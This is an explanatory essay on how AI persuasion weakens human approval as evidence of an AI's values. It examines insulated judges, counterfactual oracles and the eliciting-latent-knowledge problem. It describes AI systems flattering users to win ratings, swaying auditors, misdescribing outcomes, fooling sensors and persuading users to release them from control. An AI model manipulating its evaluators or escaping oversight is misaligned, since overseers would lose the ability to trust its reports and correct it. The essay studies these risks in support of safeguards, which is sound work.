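# Insulated judges and unexposed comparison groups as safeguards against AI persuasion

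## Why approval given after persuasion is weak evidence

Companies that build AI systems rely on human approval both when they train a system and when they decide whether it behaves well enough to use. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that first learn to continue text by processing an enormous body of writing. This stage gives a model knowledge and fluency but does little to determine how it will treat its users, so developers add a second stage of training. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the common method. People give feedback on the model's answers, and a second program, called a preference model, learns to predict what people prefer. Its predictions serve as the reward in training, which pushes the language model toward answers that the preference model scores highly. Developers have since added other methods, such as training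 on synthetic examples that they generate from written principles, but human feedback remains central.

Approval plays a role again once the model is running. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, testers report what they think after long conversations, and eventually someone asks whether the people who know the system are content with it. Certification means treating people's approval as evidence that an AI's values, the priorities that steer its conduct, are good enough to rely on. It happens by default, even without a formal scheme, whenever satisfied users and untroubled testers are the main grounds for trusting a model.

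The difficulty is that the AI talks to the people whose approval counts.

### When approval counts as evidence

An approval is informative only if an AI with bad values would have been less likely to get it. Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose 90% of judges would approve an AI with good values and 30% would approve one with bad values. A single approval then multiplies the odds that the AI is good by 90/30, or three. Now suppose that either AI can talk round half of the judges who would otherwise refuse. The good one gets 95% approval and the bad one 65%, and an approval multiplies the odds by less than 1.5. If the AI can win over nine refusers in ten, the rates are 99% and 93%, and an approval is worth almost nothing. In general, if the approval rates without persuasion are *g* for a good AI and *b* for a bad one, and the AI wins over a share *p* of refusers, the multiplier is

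(*g* + *p*(1 − *g*)) / (*b* + *p*(1 − *b*)),

which falls toward 1 as *p* rises toward 1. The judges may be perfectly sincere throughout.

The formula's result depends heavily on the assumption that good and bad AIs persuade equally well. If good AIs have better arguments, and judges can tell better arguments from worse, then hearing the arguments could make approval more informative. The experiments below provide some evidence on whether people can tell the difference.

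Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing someone's beliefs or values through communication, whether by good reasons or bad. Manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading people or bypassing their judgment. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for offering reasons that people can inspect and reject. The broad sense suits certification better, since judges who have changed their minds often cannot say whether good reasons or manipulation changed them. Exposure is contact with an AI's arguments or messages, directly or through other people. A baseline is the judgment that researchers compare against when measuring how far the AI has changed someone's views.

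Three designs are meant to supply a judgment that the AI has not shaped. An insulated judge evaluates the AI without receiving its arguments. A pre-exposure record is a judgment that a person writes down before seeing the AI's arguments. An unexposed panel is a group that the AI has not reached, whose judgments researchers compare with those of people it has reached.

### Evidence that AI moves judgment

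*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI against skilled human persuaders, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, not counting the persuaders. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a persuader (typically about 14 minutes), and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion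 4.6 points further than the debaters and 8.2 points further than the ordinary workers.

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, and they narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The coached debaters tied with the AI when the researchers limited the models to messages of about 50 words, with a delay of about a minute and a half. In the third experiment, the AI beat 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

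The fourth measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, more than three times as much. A pound is a small stake, but the result shows that the effect extends beyond survey answers.

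None of this shows whether the persuasion was good for the people persuaded, because policy questions have no correct answer to check against. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used a task that does. Participants decided how much to invest in an imaginary index and then chose between two funds that tracked it. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% at the end; the other charged 6 units and took 3%. The first fund pays more if the investor puts in less than about 67 units per period, and the second pays more above that amount. This is true whatever the market does, so an investor's attitude to risk can't justify the wrong choice. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then advised the investors. The researchers had instructed it to promote one of the funds, which they picked at random, and in the basic version investors did not know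 about these instructions.

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. This rose to 87% when the chatbot promoted the better fund and fell to 34% when it promoted the worse one. In a separate check, the same model identified the better fund 99% of the time when given a neutral request, so ignorance does not explain the drop. The drop also occurred in a group that chose well without advice. Among people who invested larger sums, 88% chose the better fund on their own, but fewer than half did after the chatbot argued for the worse one.

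If taking the recommended fund counts as a form of approval, these figures can be used in the formula. Investors without advice chose a fund 64% of the time when it was the better one and 36% of the time when it was the worse, a ratio of about 1.75. When the chatbot promoted the fund, the rates were 87% and 66%, and the ratio fell to about 1.33. The chatbot won over a larger share of the people who would have chosen wrongly than of those who would have chosen rightly, but the difference was too small to keep the ratio from falling. Refusal became stronger evidence, because investors turned down the promoted fund 34% of the time when it was the worse one and only 13% when it was the better. A refusal after persuasion therefore deserves more attention than an approval.

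People who get bad advice do not reliably like it less. Greubel and colleagues' investors were slightly less satisfied when the chatbot had pushed the worse fund (3.75 out of 5) than when it had pushed the better one (4.08). In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The model could both raise and lower belief. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the listener's sense that it had been making things up.

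Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections reversed the harm, that an instruction to use only accurate information made the model sharply less effective at promoting conspiracies, and that one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. But the instruction and the refusal both depend on good conduct by the developer or the model, which is what certification is supposed to establish.

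Warning the judges would be much easier than insulating them, but so far it has not worked well. In another version of the fund experiment, investors knew that their bank supplied the chatbot and stood to gain from their choice, and the chatbot swayed them just as much. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that reduce conspiracy beliefs, likewise found no detectable weakening of the effect when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them. The effect depended on facts and counterarguments, and it largely went away when the researchers told the AI to persuade without them. That is reassuring when the facts are right. It also suggests why a warning does so little, since someone on guard against tricks has no particular defence against a series of relevant-sounding claims.

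People may be less guarded when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the persuasive replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants what they were talking to, so this effect probably adds to the advantage they measured.

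All these experiments gave the AI a side to argue, unlike ordinary use. The best evidence on ordinary use is Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that a conversation would lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that rate would still mean about 76,000 severe cases. The other two kinds were rarer.

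The ratings matter most for certification. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But approval fell well below average when the transcript showed that a user had acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that was not theirs, and users often expressed regret in these transcripts. Approval stayed above average when a user had come to believe something false, presumably because the user had not noticed.

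The finding is limited because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer to the same question. Most of the distortion also came from the model flattering and agreeing with users who wanted validation, rather than persuading them to adopt different views. For training, though, why the ratings are skewed matters less than which responses they favour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher.

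### How strong AI persuasion is, and how strong it could become

Sceptics have a good case, and a study from November 2026 strengthened it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument.

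The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on a new donation. Even immediately after the conversation, only 48% of the people who had opposed a policy switched to supporting it.

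Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies already had superhuman persuaders, we should see the results, and finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, defines persuasion broadly, including relationship-building, mass persuasion and much else besides debate. By that definition, Linch places today's AI between the median human and the median professional, giving more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to experiments in contrived settings.

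Most of this concerns reach, which is not the problem in certification. Voters can ignore a chatbot, but a tester whose job is to assess an AI has agreed to talk to it, possibly for hours. The tester is therefore far more like Kalla's participants in the open conversation than those in the stealth group. Fading helps if somebody asks the tester again months later, but testers usually report straight away, and an AI in daily use can repeat the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, and they name people who audit AI systems among those whose judgment a misaligned AI might sway. Kalla's result is more reassuring about ordinary users, whose opinions seem to change little after casual contact.

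Tadepalli quotes two predictions that AI will become much more persuasive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. Elon Musk expected in October 2026 that super-persuasive machines would win over many people, perhaps himself included. Nobody has shown that an AI can persuade every person of every claim. The experiments described above cover single topics such as a policy, a fund or a conspiracy theory. Other work has found that AI can shift moral views too, but none of these experiments asked participants to judge whether an AI's own values were fit to rely on.

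The advantage an AI gains by making more claims may be limited. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, true or false. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed-down version about 12, so tripling the claims went with a gain of roughly 4 points. If that pattern held, another 4 points would take more than 100 claims, or over 5,000 words at the same density, which few people would read in 15 minutes.

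An AI seems to have more room to become persuasive in other ways, such as choosing its arguments better, building a relationship over months, or lying. Researchers are mostly not allowed to let an AI lie to people who have not agreed to take part, so laboratory results may understate what a model can do. Linch points to a covert study on a Reddit debating forum in which GPT-4o, posing as people with invented life stories, seems to have changed minds at a rate around the 98th percentile of real users. In OpenAI's internal test on similar material, raters had placed the same model's arguments at about the 78th percentile. One ethically dubious study cannot settle the matter, but it is evidence against treating today's laboratory figures as an upper limit.

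### What the three designs are worth at different strengths

If AI persuasion gets no stronger than it is now, insulating judges from it corrects for bias, often only modestly. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments moved opinion by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, which is enough to change a close verdict but not a lopsided one. Keeping judges away from the arguments also withholds useful information, because much of what an AI tells people is true. The investors who got honest advice, for example, did far better than those who got none. For a one-off approval with a wide margin, it may be sensible to let the judges hear the arguments and check a sample of the judges against people who haven't heard them.

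Small errors in approval matter more in training than in testing, and they can matter even with today's models, long before anyone builds a superhuman persuader. A tester's bias affects one verdict, but training repeatedly adjusts the model toward whatever scores well. If people slightly prefer answers that mislead them, the next model will tend to give more of those answers.

If AI persuasion grows much stronger, approval from people exposed to it will tend to lose its value as evidence, and only judgments from people the AI has not influenced will remain informative. Insulated judges and unexposed comparison groups would then be more valuable but also harder to maintain, because a stronger persuader has more effect on the people who repeat its arguments to others.

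Uncertainty about whether AI persuasion will level off affects some safeguards more than others. Developers can recruit insulated judges when they need them, provided such people still exist, but they can only record people's pre-exposure views before exposure happens. If persuasion levels off, a company that collected these records will have wasted money on some surveys, but a company that waited and guessed wrong can't collect them later.

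## Judges who never hear the AI's arguments

Developers can recruit insulated judges whenever they need them, but they first have to decide what to keep from the judges, because an AI can influence someone it has never talked to. A workable definition is that a judge is insulated on a question if their verdict would have been the same whatever the AI had argued, as long as the AI's conduct and its consequences stayed the same.

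### What insulation has to keep out

The AI's arguments are the easiest thing to block. A rule that judges may not talk to the system or read anything it wrote in its own defence blocks most of them, provided nobody includes the AI's reasoning in a summary the judges read.

A judge who reads no arguments can still receive evidence that the AI selected. If an AI searches ten thousand records of its own behaviour and hands over the fifty most flattering, the judge will be misled even if every record is genuine. To prevent this, somebody else has to choose the evidence, for example by drawing records at random or by listing the measurements they want before the AI starts work.

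People the AI has already persuaded are harder to keep away from judges. A colleague who has worked with the system for a month may sincerely repeat its arguments over lunch without saying where they came from. A judge can be insulated from the AI's arguments and still be exposed to its evidence or to people it has persuaded, so anyone who claims to have used insulated judges should say what the judges were insulated from.

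The judge can still look at records of the AI's behaviour, measured outcomes, and descriptions of what would probably happen if it got its way. This is harder with chatbots, because most of their behaviour consists of words. A transcript in which an assistant talks someone out of seeing a doctor records behaviour but also contains the argument for not seeing a doctor. One solution is to show judges the request, the recommendation and the result, without the conversation in between. In Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment, for instance, an investor putting in 100 units per period would keep 89.2 units of each payment in one fund and 91.2 in the other, before any market gains. A judge who knows which fund the chatbot recommended can tell whether the advice was bad without reading the pitch, but few questions about values can be settled by arithmetic like this.

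### One policy, two judges

Suppose a county asks an AI how to spend its health budget. The AI proposes closing two of the five rural clinics and using the savings to send nurses to patients' homes. Two residents, Ana and Ben, assess the plan.

Ana reads the AI's case for the plan, which is that the two clinics are half empty, a similar district cut hospital admissions after making the same change, and average travel time will fall from 15 minutes to 14.5. Ben doesn't see that case and instead gets the text of the plan, the budget, patient numbers and a table of travel times. County staff had listed these documents before they consulted the AI.

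The table covers 2,000 patients, who each travel about 15 minutes now. Under the plan, 1,000 of them would get home visits and stop travelling, 600 would see no change, and 400 would travel 50 minutes. The average would fall to 14.5 minutes, so what the AI told Ana was true. Ana approves the plan, but Ben rejects it because a fifth of the patients would spend more than three times as long travelling.

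Ben saw a problem that an average in the AI's case had obscured. But Ana knew about the other district, and if its results are sound, they might outweigh the longer journeys. Their disagreement doesn't show who is right, or even that the AI's case had any effect, since two people can easily disagree about clinics without it. To measure the effect, the county would have to give Ana's materials to a random half of a large group and Ben's to the other half. If 80% of the people who saw the AI's case approved and 50% of the others did, the case would have raised approval by 30 points. Staff would still have to check its claims to learn whether it had informed people or misled them.

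Ben's verdict also depends on who put his documents together. If the AI had done it, it might have left out the travel table. And if Ana is his sister, he has probably heard about the half-empty clinics from her.

### Judging a future from outside it

Ben was judging a proposal that had not yet changed anyone. Judging is harder when an AI's plans would change the people who later judge those plans. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) proposed a remedy in an appendix on subtle manipulation in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work on AI safety.

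Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, people score the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the sequence with the best score. But some sequences would earn a good score by tampering with the camera.

The appendices extend this to an AI that acts on people's behalf for a very long time. People today can't score the distant future, which may depend on ideas nobody has had yet. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest a chain of delegation. A person judges only the next day or so and chooses whom to trust with later judgments, usually their own future self. That delegate then does the same, and so on. The AI picks the action it predicts the last delegate would like. Small errors could build up along the chain, but people already run this risk whenever their choices affect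 who they will become.

The trouble is that the later delegates live in the future that the AI has brought about. It may be much easier to make them happy with whatever they get than to get them something good, which might require the AI to earn money in a competitive economy. The proposed remedy is to have someone else do the scoring, a person who does not live in the future under evaluation. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

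Premise 1: The AI chooses between plans by the score that some person would give to each plan's predicted future.

If the person scoring a plan lives in the predicted future, the plan can score higher either by improving that future or by making the person easier to please.

Premise 3: Making the person easier to please will sometimes be the cheaper option.

Premise 4: If the evaluator lives outside the predicted future, nothing the plan does to its inhabitants changes the evaluator's standards.

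Premise 5: The evaluator gets a truthful description of the predicted future.

Premise 6: The evaluator does not give credit for the inhabitants' satisfaction regardless of how it came about.

Conclusion: A plan cannot raise its score by making the inhabitants easy to please.

Suppose an AI chooses whichever of two plans gets the higher score. Plan X leads to a life that people today would rate 7 out of 10. Plan Y leads to one they would rate 4, but it also lowers the inhabitants' expectations so far that they add 5 points to anything. If the inhabitants do the scoring, X gets 7 and Y gets 9, so the AI chooses Y. An outsider with today's standards would score them 7 and 4, so the AI would choose X. Nobody has to detect the manipulation in plan Y, because it adds nothing to the outsider's score and the AI therefore has no reason to attempt it.

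The first premise describes an AI that chooses plans by their predicted consequences, which is not quite how developers train today's language models. But the problem still occurs in ordinary training. A user who clicks thumbs-up at the end of a conversation has just been through it, so is in much the same position as the inhabitants of plan Y.

Premise 4 is true but limited, because the outsiders in the proposal live in a different possible future that also contains the AI. The AI can't win approval for a plan by influencing the people who would live under it. But if it would make people more trusting in every future it considers, the outsiders will be more trusting too. Separating evaluators from inhabitants therefore removes one incentive to manipulate people, but doesn't guarantee that anyone remains unpersuaded.

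The conclusion depends on premise 6, which Christiano and colleagues leave unstated. An outsider who gives credit for cheerfulness will still reward plan Y if the inhabitants seem cheerful. Ignoring cheerfulness entirely would also be a mistake, since people's contentment usually counts for something. The outsider therefore has to find out why the inhabitants are content, which makes the judgment depend more on the description.

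Another difficulty, this one acknowledged in the proposal, is that the evaluator may have different preferences from everyone in the world they are judging. After ten years of home nursing, the county's patients might prefer it for good reasons that an outsider has never had reason to learn. To someone who hasn't lived through the change, a preference people acquired from experience can look just like one an AI talked them into.

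Christiano and colleagues think the basic idea can probably work, but they warn of serious complications. They describe it as a special case of decoupling, which Everitt proposed in 2018. The idea is a sketch for choosing an AI's goals, and nobody has tested it as a way of certifying an AI's values. Their evaluator is separate from the people being evaluated but isn't strictly insulated, and may still hear plenty of argument from AI. They suggest that people choosing a delegate could get help from machines, for instance by listening to two powerful AI systems debate the choice.

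### Whether the description is true

The argument depends mostly on premise 5. The outsider can't visit a future that hasn't happened, so they learn about it by questioning the AI whose plan is under review. If its answers can be false, the AI doesn't need to manipulate the inhabitants, because it can get the same score by misdescribing them.

Developers would presumably train the AI to answer honestly, but the training could go wrong without anyone intending it. Trainers can mark answers only in cases they understand. They might ask thousands of times whether the diamond is still in the vault, using simple break-ins and obvious tampering. An honest reporter, which reports what the AI's internal model contains, passes this training. So does a reporter that merely predicts what a human would conclude from the footage, which Christiano and colleagues call a human simulator. The two give identical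 answers wherever the human is right, so the marks can't show which one the training has produced. When faked footage fools everyone, the honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

A human simulator would undo much of the benefit of an outside evaluator. If the outsider asked the simulator whether the county's patients were better off, it would give the answer a human observer would have reached from the available evidence. Much of that evidence would be the patients' own reports. If the AI had persuaded the patients, the outsider would still receive their opinions, presented as a neutral description.

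Systematic errors in the trainers' marks favour a human simulator over an honest reporter, because the simulator reproduces those errors. Christiano and colleagues consider a case in which trainers would need a billion data points without a single error. They think this might be achievable, for example if people penalise only the answers they are sure are wrong and an AI critic points out where they may have made mistakes. But they concede that a sophisticated enough AI might be able to make a person doubt anything. Trainers whom the AI had persuaded would introduce systematic errors that favour the human simulator, so they may need insulation too.

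Extra cameras would help, and so would sending a person to look. Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, since a capable enough AI might fool every sensor. In their worst case, the AI incapacitates the human inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

The research aims at "narrow" elicitation, meaning truthful answers to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. Such answers would be enough to tell healthy people from actors trained to look happy or machines built to resemble people, but not to tell chance events from a clever plan that works in ways people don't understand. Someone skilfully talked into a position they would not really endorse might look perfectly normal. Christiano and colleagues do not plan to ask the AI about subtle manipulation, and hope to deal with it by comparing many possible futures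 instead. Even if narrow elicitation were solved, the outsider could confirm that the inhabitants were alive, fed and unhurt, but not that they had come to like the plan for good reasons.

In December 2021 the three authors were optimistic that a year's work would bring either significant progress toward a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Later, on the Alignment Research Center's blog, Christiano reviewed several more proposals from other researchers and gave counterexamples he thought would break each of them.

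Experiments have been more encouraging than the theory. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024) describes models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity rather than its answers, recovered the right answers even on problems harder than the ones they were trained on. An outside evaluator needs a method that carries over from easy questions to hard ones in this way. But the researchers could tell when a probe was working because they had planted the errors and knew the correct answers, and nobody has known answers to check against when judging whether a future population is content for good reasons.

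The *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* topic page on the forum LessWrong, last edited in January 2025, still described the problem as open, and no general solution seems to have appeared by late 2026. For now, insulated judges can assess what an AI has already done more reliably than what it would do with more power. People who don't depend on the AI can supply logs, accounts and measurements of its past actions, but judges need a prediction of what it would do with more power, and for complicated plans the best predictor may be the AI itself.

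### A judge who gets no description at all

Christiano had earlier proposed a judge who would not need the AI's descriptions. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) takes up what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which is giving an AI a procedure for determining its goal instead of stating the goal directly. Christiano's procedure is a thought experiment in mathematical form. It starts from a precise description of a human mind and imagines that person thinking in isolation, with as much time and computing power as they need. Whatever goal they settle on becomes the AI's goal. Nobody ever puts a person in this position, so the AI has to reason about what they would decide. *Indirect decision theory* gives a shorter version, in which the value of a world is how good Christiano would judge it to be after idealised reflection.

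This insulation is about as thorough as possible, because the deliberator's answer follows from the definition, as the digits of pi do. Even an AI that had persuaded every living person would not have changed it. The isolation could still fail from the inside. With so much computing power, the deliberator might build an AI to help, or work out what the real AI would like them to write and be swayed by it.

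The drawback is that the deliberator has to decide what matters in every possible world without seeing the actual one, whereas Ben had a table of travel times. Christiano claimed only that the proposal was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

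Isolating judges does not make their verdict authoritative either. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith doubts that what an idealised version of oneself would conclude can be a privileged standard of value. One problem he lists is circularity, because choosing which conditions count as ideal already takes value judgments. Another is indeterminacy, because different reasonable choices could lead the same person to different conclusions. A third is passivity, because waiting for the result treats one's values as something to look up, when some of them may be up to the person to decide. Insulated judges raise a smaller version of the difficulty of choosing conditions. Somebody has to decide who they are, what they read and how long they have, and those decisions can affect the verdict even if the AI has no part in them.

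The 2021 delegation chain is a later attempt at indirect normativity. It replaces a single imaginary thinker with a series of people who live in the world and can ask questions about it, so it needs truthful answers.

### Blinded assessors in medical trials

Medicine has the best measurements of what happens when judges don't know something that might sway them. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, and an assessor later decides whether each patient has improved. A blinded assessor doesn't know which group the patient was in.

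The most direct evidence comes from trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors for the same outcome. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) found 21 such trials with usable data, covering 4,391 patients. Most outcomes called for judgment, such as whether a wound had healed or how well a patient could function. For each trial, they used each set of assessments to calculate an odds ratio, which is the odds of treatment failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the comparison group. They then divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one. A result below 1 means the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better.

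The pooled result was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found that a treatment cut failures from 50% to 40%, unblinded assessors with a bias of that size would report a cut from 50% to about 30%, doubling the apparent benefit.

In the trials with data on agreement, blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, and reclassifying about 3% of patients would have been enough to remove the bias in a typical trial. Unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures in both groups, but the gap was larger among treated patients (35%) than in the comparison groups (18%). A panel judging an AI can likewise be biased enough to change the result even when its exposed and insulated members mostly agree.

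Other kinds of outcome show a similar pattern. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page and colleagues, 2016) reports that lack of blinding exaggerated effects on subjective measurement scales by 0.23 standard deviations. For outcomes measured as the time until some event, it cites a ratio of 0.73 from another within-trial review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014).

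Later estimates of the bias are mostly smaller. A review that searched up to 2024 and pooled yes-or-no outcomes with measurement scales found a ratio of 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92) across 43 trials, though its wider mix of outcomes makes this figure not strictly comparable with 0.64. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) combined three sets of within-trial comparisons, covering 83 trials in total, and found a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), which they rated as moderate-certainty evidence. With that ratio, unblinded assessors in the illustration above would report failures falling to about 36% instead of the true 40%.

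Moustgaard, Clayton, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2020) reported the main contrary result in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. They compared trials that had blinded assessors with trials of similar treatments that did not. Across 46 meta-analyses with subjective outcomes, the ratio of the estimated effects was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18), or no average difference. They suggested that blinding may matter less than researchers believe, or that their method may have missed its effect because separate trials differ in many other ways. They recommended repeating the study and continuing to blind assessors in the meantime.

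The within-trial comparisons deserve more weight in judging whether knowing something shifts a judge's verdict, because the treatment is the same and so, for the most part, are the patients. But they come from unusual trials, and their results vary widely. In Hróbjartsson and colleagues' review, the ratio in individual trials ran from 0.02 to 14.4, so some unblinded assessors were harder on the new treatment than the blinded ones were. Unblinded judges therefore seem to be somewhat biased on average and occasionally very biased, and it seems hard to predict which ones will be very biased.

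Trial researchers also know that blinding can fail. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors* describes a pilot trial in which the assessors' guesses about group assignments tended to be right, possibly because participants had accidentally given them clues. *Study Protocol: Efficacy of Jintiange Capsule in Lumbar Disc Herniation* (2026) describes some simple precautions. Assessors are kept physically apart from the treatment team, and patients are reminded before each assessment not to reveal their group. At the end, the researchers will ask the assessors to guess each patient's group and compare the results with the 50% expected from chance.

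A developer could run the same check by asking insulated judges to guess which option the AI had recommended. Guesses no better than chance would be reassuring, but accurate guesses would be harder to interpret, since judges could also guess correctly if the AI had recommended the obviously better option.

The medical figures are a poor guide to how much an AI's arguments would bias a judge. The unblinded assessors in these trials may simply have hoped that the new treatment worked, without anyone trying to persuade them. An AI that argues its case could add to such hopes, so the bias might well be larger. Blinding also takes little useful information from a medical assessor, because knowing which treatment a patient had doesn't help anyone see whether a wound has closed. A judge who never hears the AI's arguments may miss something they need. Unlike the assessor, who can examine the wound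 directly, the judge may also see only what the AI or its developer provides.

"Healed" also has a fairly settled meaning, which "good values" does not. In Hróbjartsson and colleagues' review, the ratio was 0.55 for the most subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones. That difference could be due to chance, and there was no clear link with subjectivity in the larger pool of trials either. If the link is real, judgments about an AI's values would be among the most vulnerable to bias. Developers could test this by copying the design of these trials and having insulated and exposed judges assess the same cases.

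## Feedback that the AI's words cannot change

Keeping arguments away from judges takes constant effort, and a capable AI that benefits from persuading them may find a way around the restrictions. Developers could instead ensure that persuading an evaluator never raises the AI's score, so that training would not encourage persuasion. Researchers have developed several schemes for doing this since 2017, mostly for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. They designed these schemes to train AI systems safely, and using them to certify an AI's values goes beyond that purpose.

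### Incentive and influence

An AI influences someone's opinion if the opinion would have been different if the AI had acted differently. It has an incentive to influence the opinion if doing so would raise its score. Either can occur without the other. A weather forecaster paid for accuracy changes how many people carry umbrellas but gains nothing by it. A salesman on commission has an incentive to change customers' minds, even if his pitch is too weak to persuade any of them.

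*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tests for incentives using a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. An AI can have an incentive to control a person's opinion only if a path of arrows runs from the AI's action to the opinion and on to the AI's reward. Insulating a judge breaks the link between action and opinion. The training schemes mostly leave that link in place and stop the changed opinion from affecting the reward. People may still change their minds because of what the AI tells them, but the AI's reward no longer depends on whether they do.

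### A reward paid only when nobody reads the answer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI that can act only by answering questions. As a worst case, they assume that escaping human control would earn it the highest possible reward and that some answer would persuade its users to let it out. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its reason to give the persuasive answer, but also any reason to give a useful one.

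Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, relies on occasionally hiding an answer. Someone asks for a quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle replies with a number *o*. A random draw then decides what happens. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. With some small probability there is an "erasure" instead: nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits until *F* is known and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If *E* stands for an erasure, and *I_E* is 1 when one happens and 0 otherwise, the reward is

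*R* = *I_E* · *S*(*F*, *o*).

*S* is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest average score to someone who reports the expected value of *F*. Minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², is a common choice. Since nobody reads *o* in an erasure, *o* cannot change *F* there, and the oracle's expected reward works out as

−P(*E*) · [Var(*F* | *E*) + (E(*F* | *E*) − *o*)²].

The variance term measures how unpredictable *F* is when nobody reads the answer, and the oracle cannot change it. The other term is smallest when *o* = E(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* given an erasure, so that is the oracle's best answer. The oracle gains no reward by persuading a reader to release it, because people only read answers whose reward is already fixed at zero.

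The probability of an erasure affects how fast the oracle learns but not which answer is best. With one erasure per 100 questions, 10,000 questions provide only 100 training examples. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post, restates the design as a training method. The developer trains the system on a random sample of its answers, which nobody reads, and uses the rest without training on them. The system answers before the sample is drawn, so it cannot give careful answers in training and different ones in use.

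### When the answer changes the outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, each company earns a fixed amount. If people do read it, investors and customers react, and the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. Take a company that would earn 6. The oracle forecasts 6, people read the forecast, and the company actually earns

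0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict what happens when nobody sees the forecast.

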